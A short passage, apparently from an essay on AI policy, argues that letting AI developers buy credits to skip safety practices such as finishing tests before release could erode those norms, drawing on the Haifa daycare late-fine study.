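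The findings on parents and laboratory students may not carry over to AI developers, partly because $15 million is not a token fee. But safety teams also often rely on norms, such as not releasing a model before its tests are finished, and a credit would give managers an acceptable reason to break them. Ending the trading might not restore those norms. When the Haifa centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving as late as they had while it was in force.
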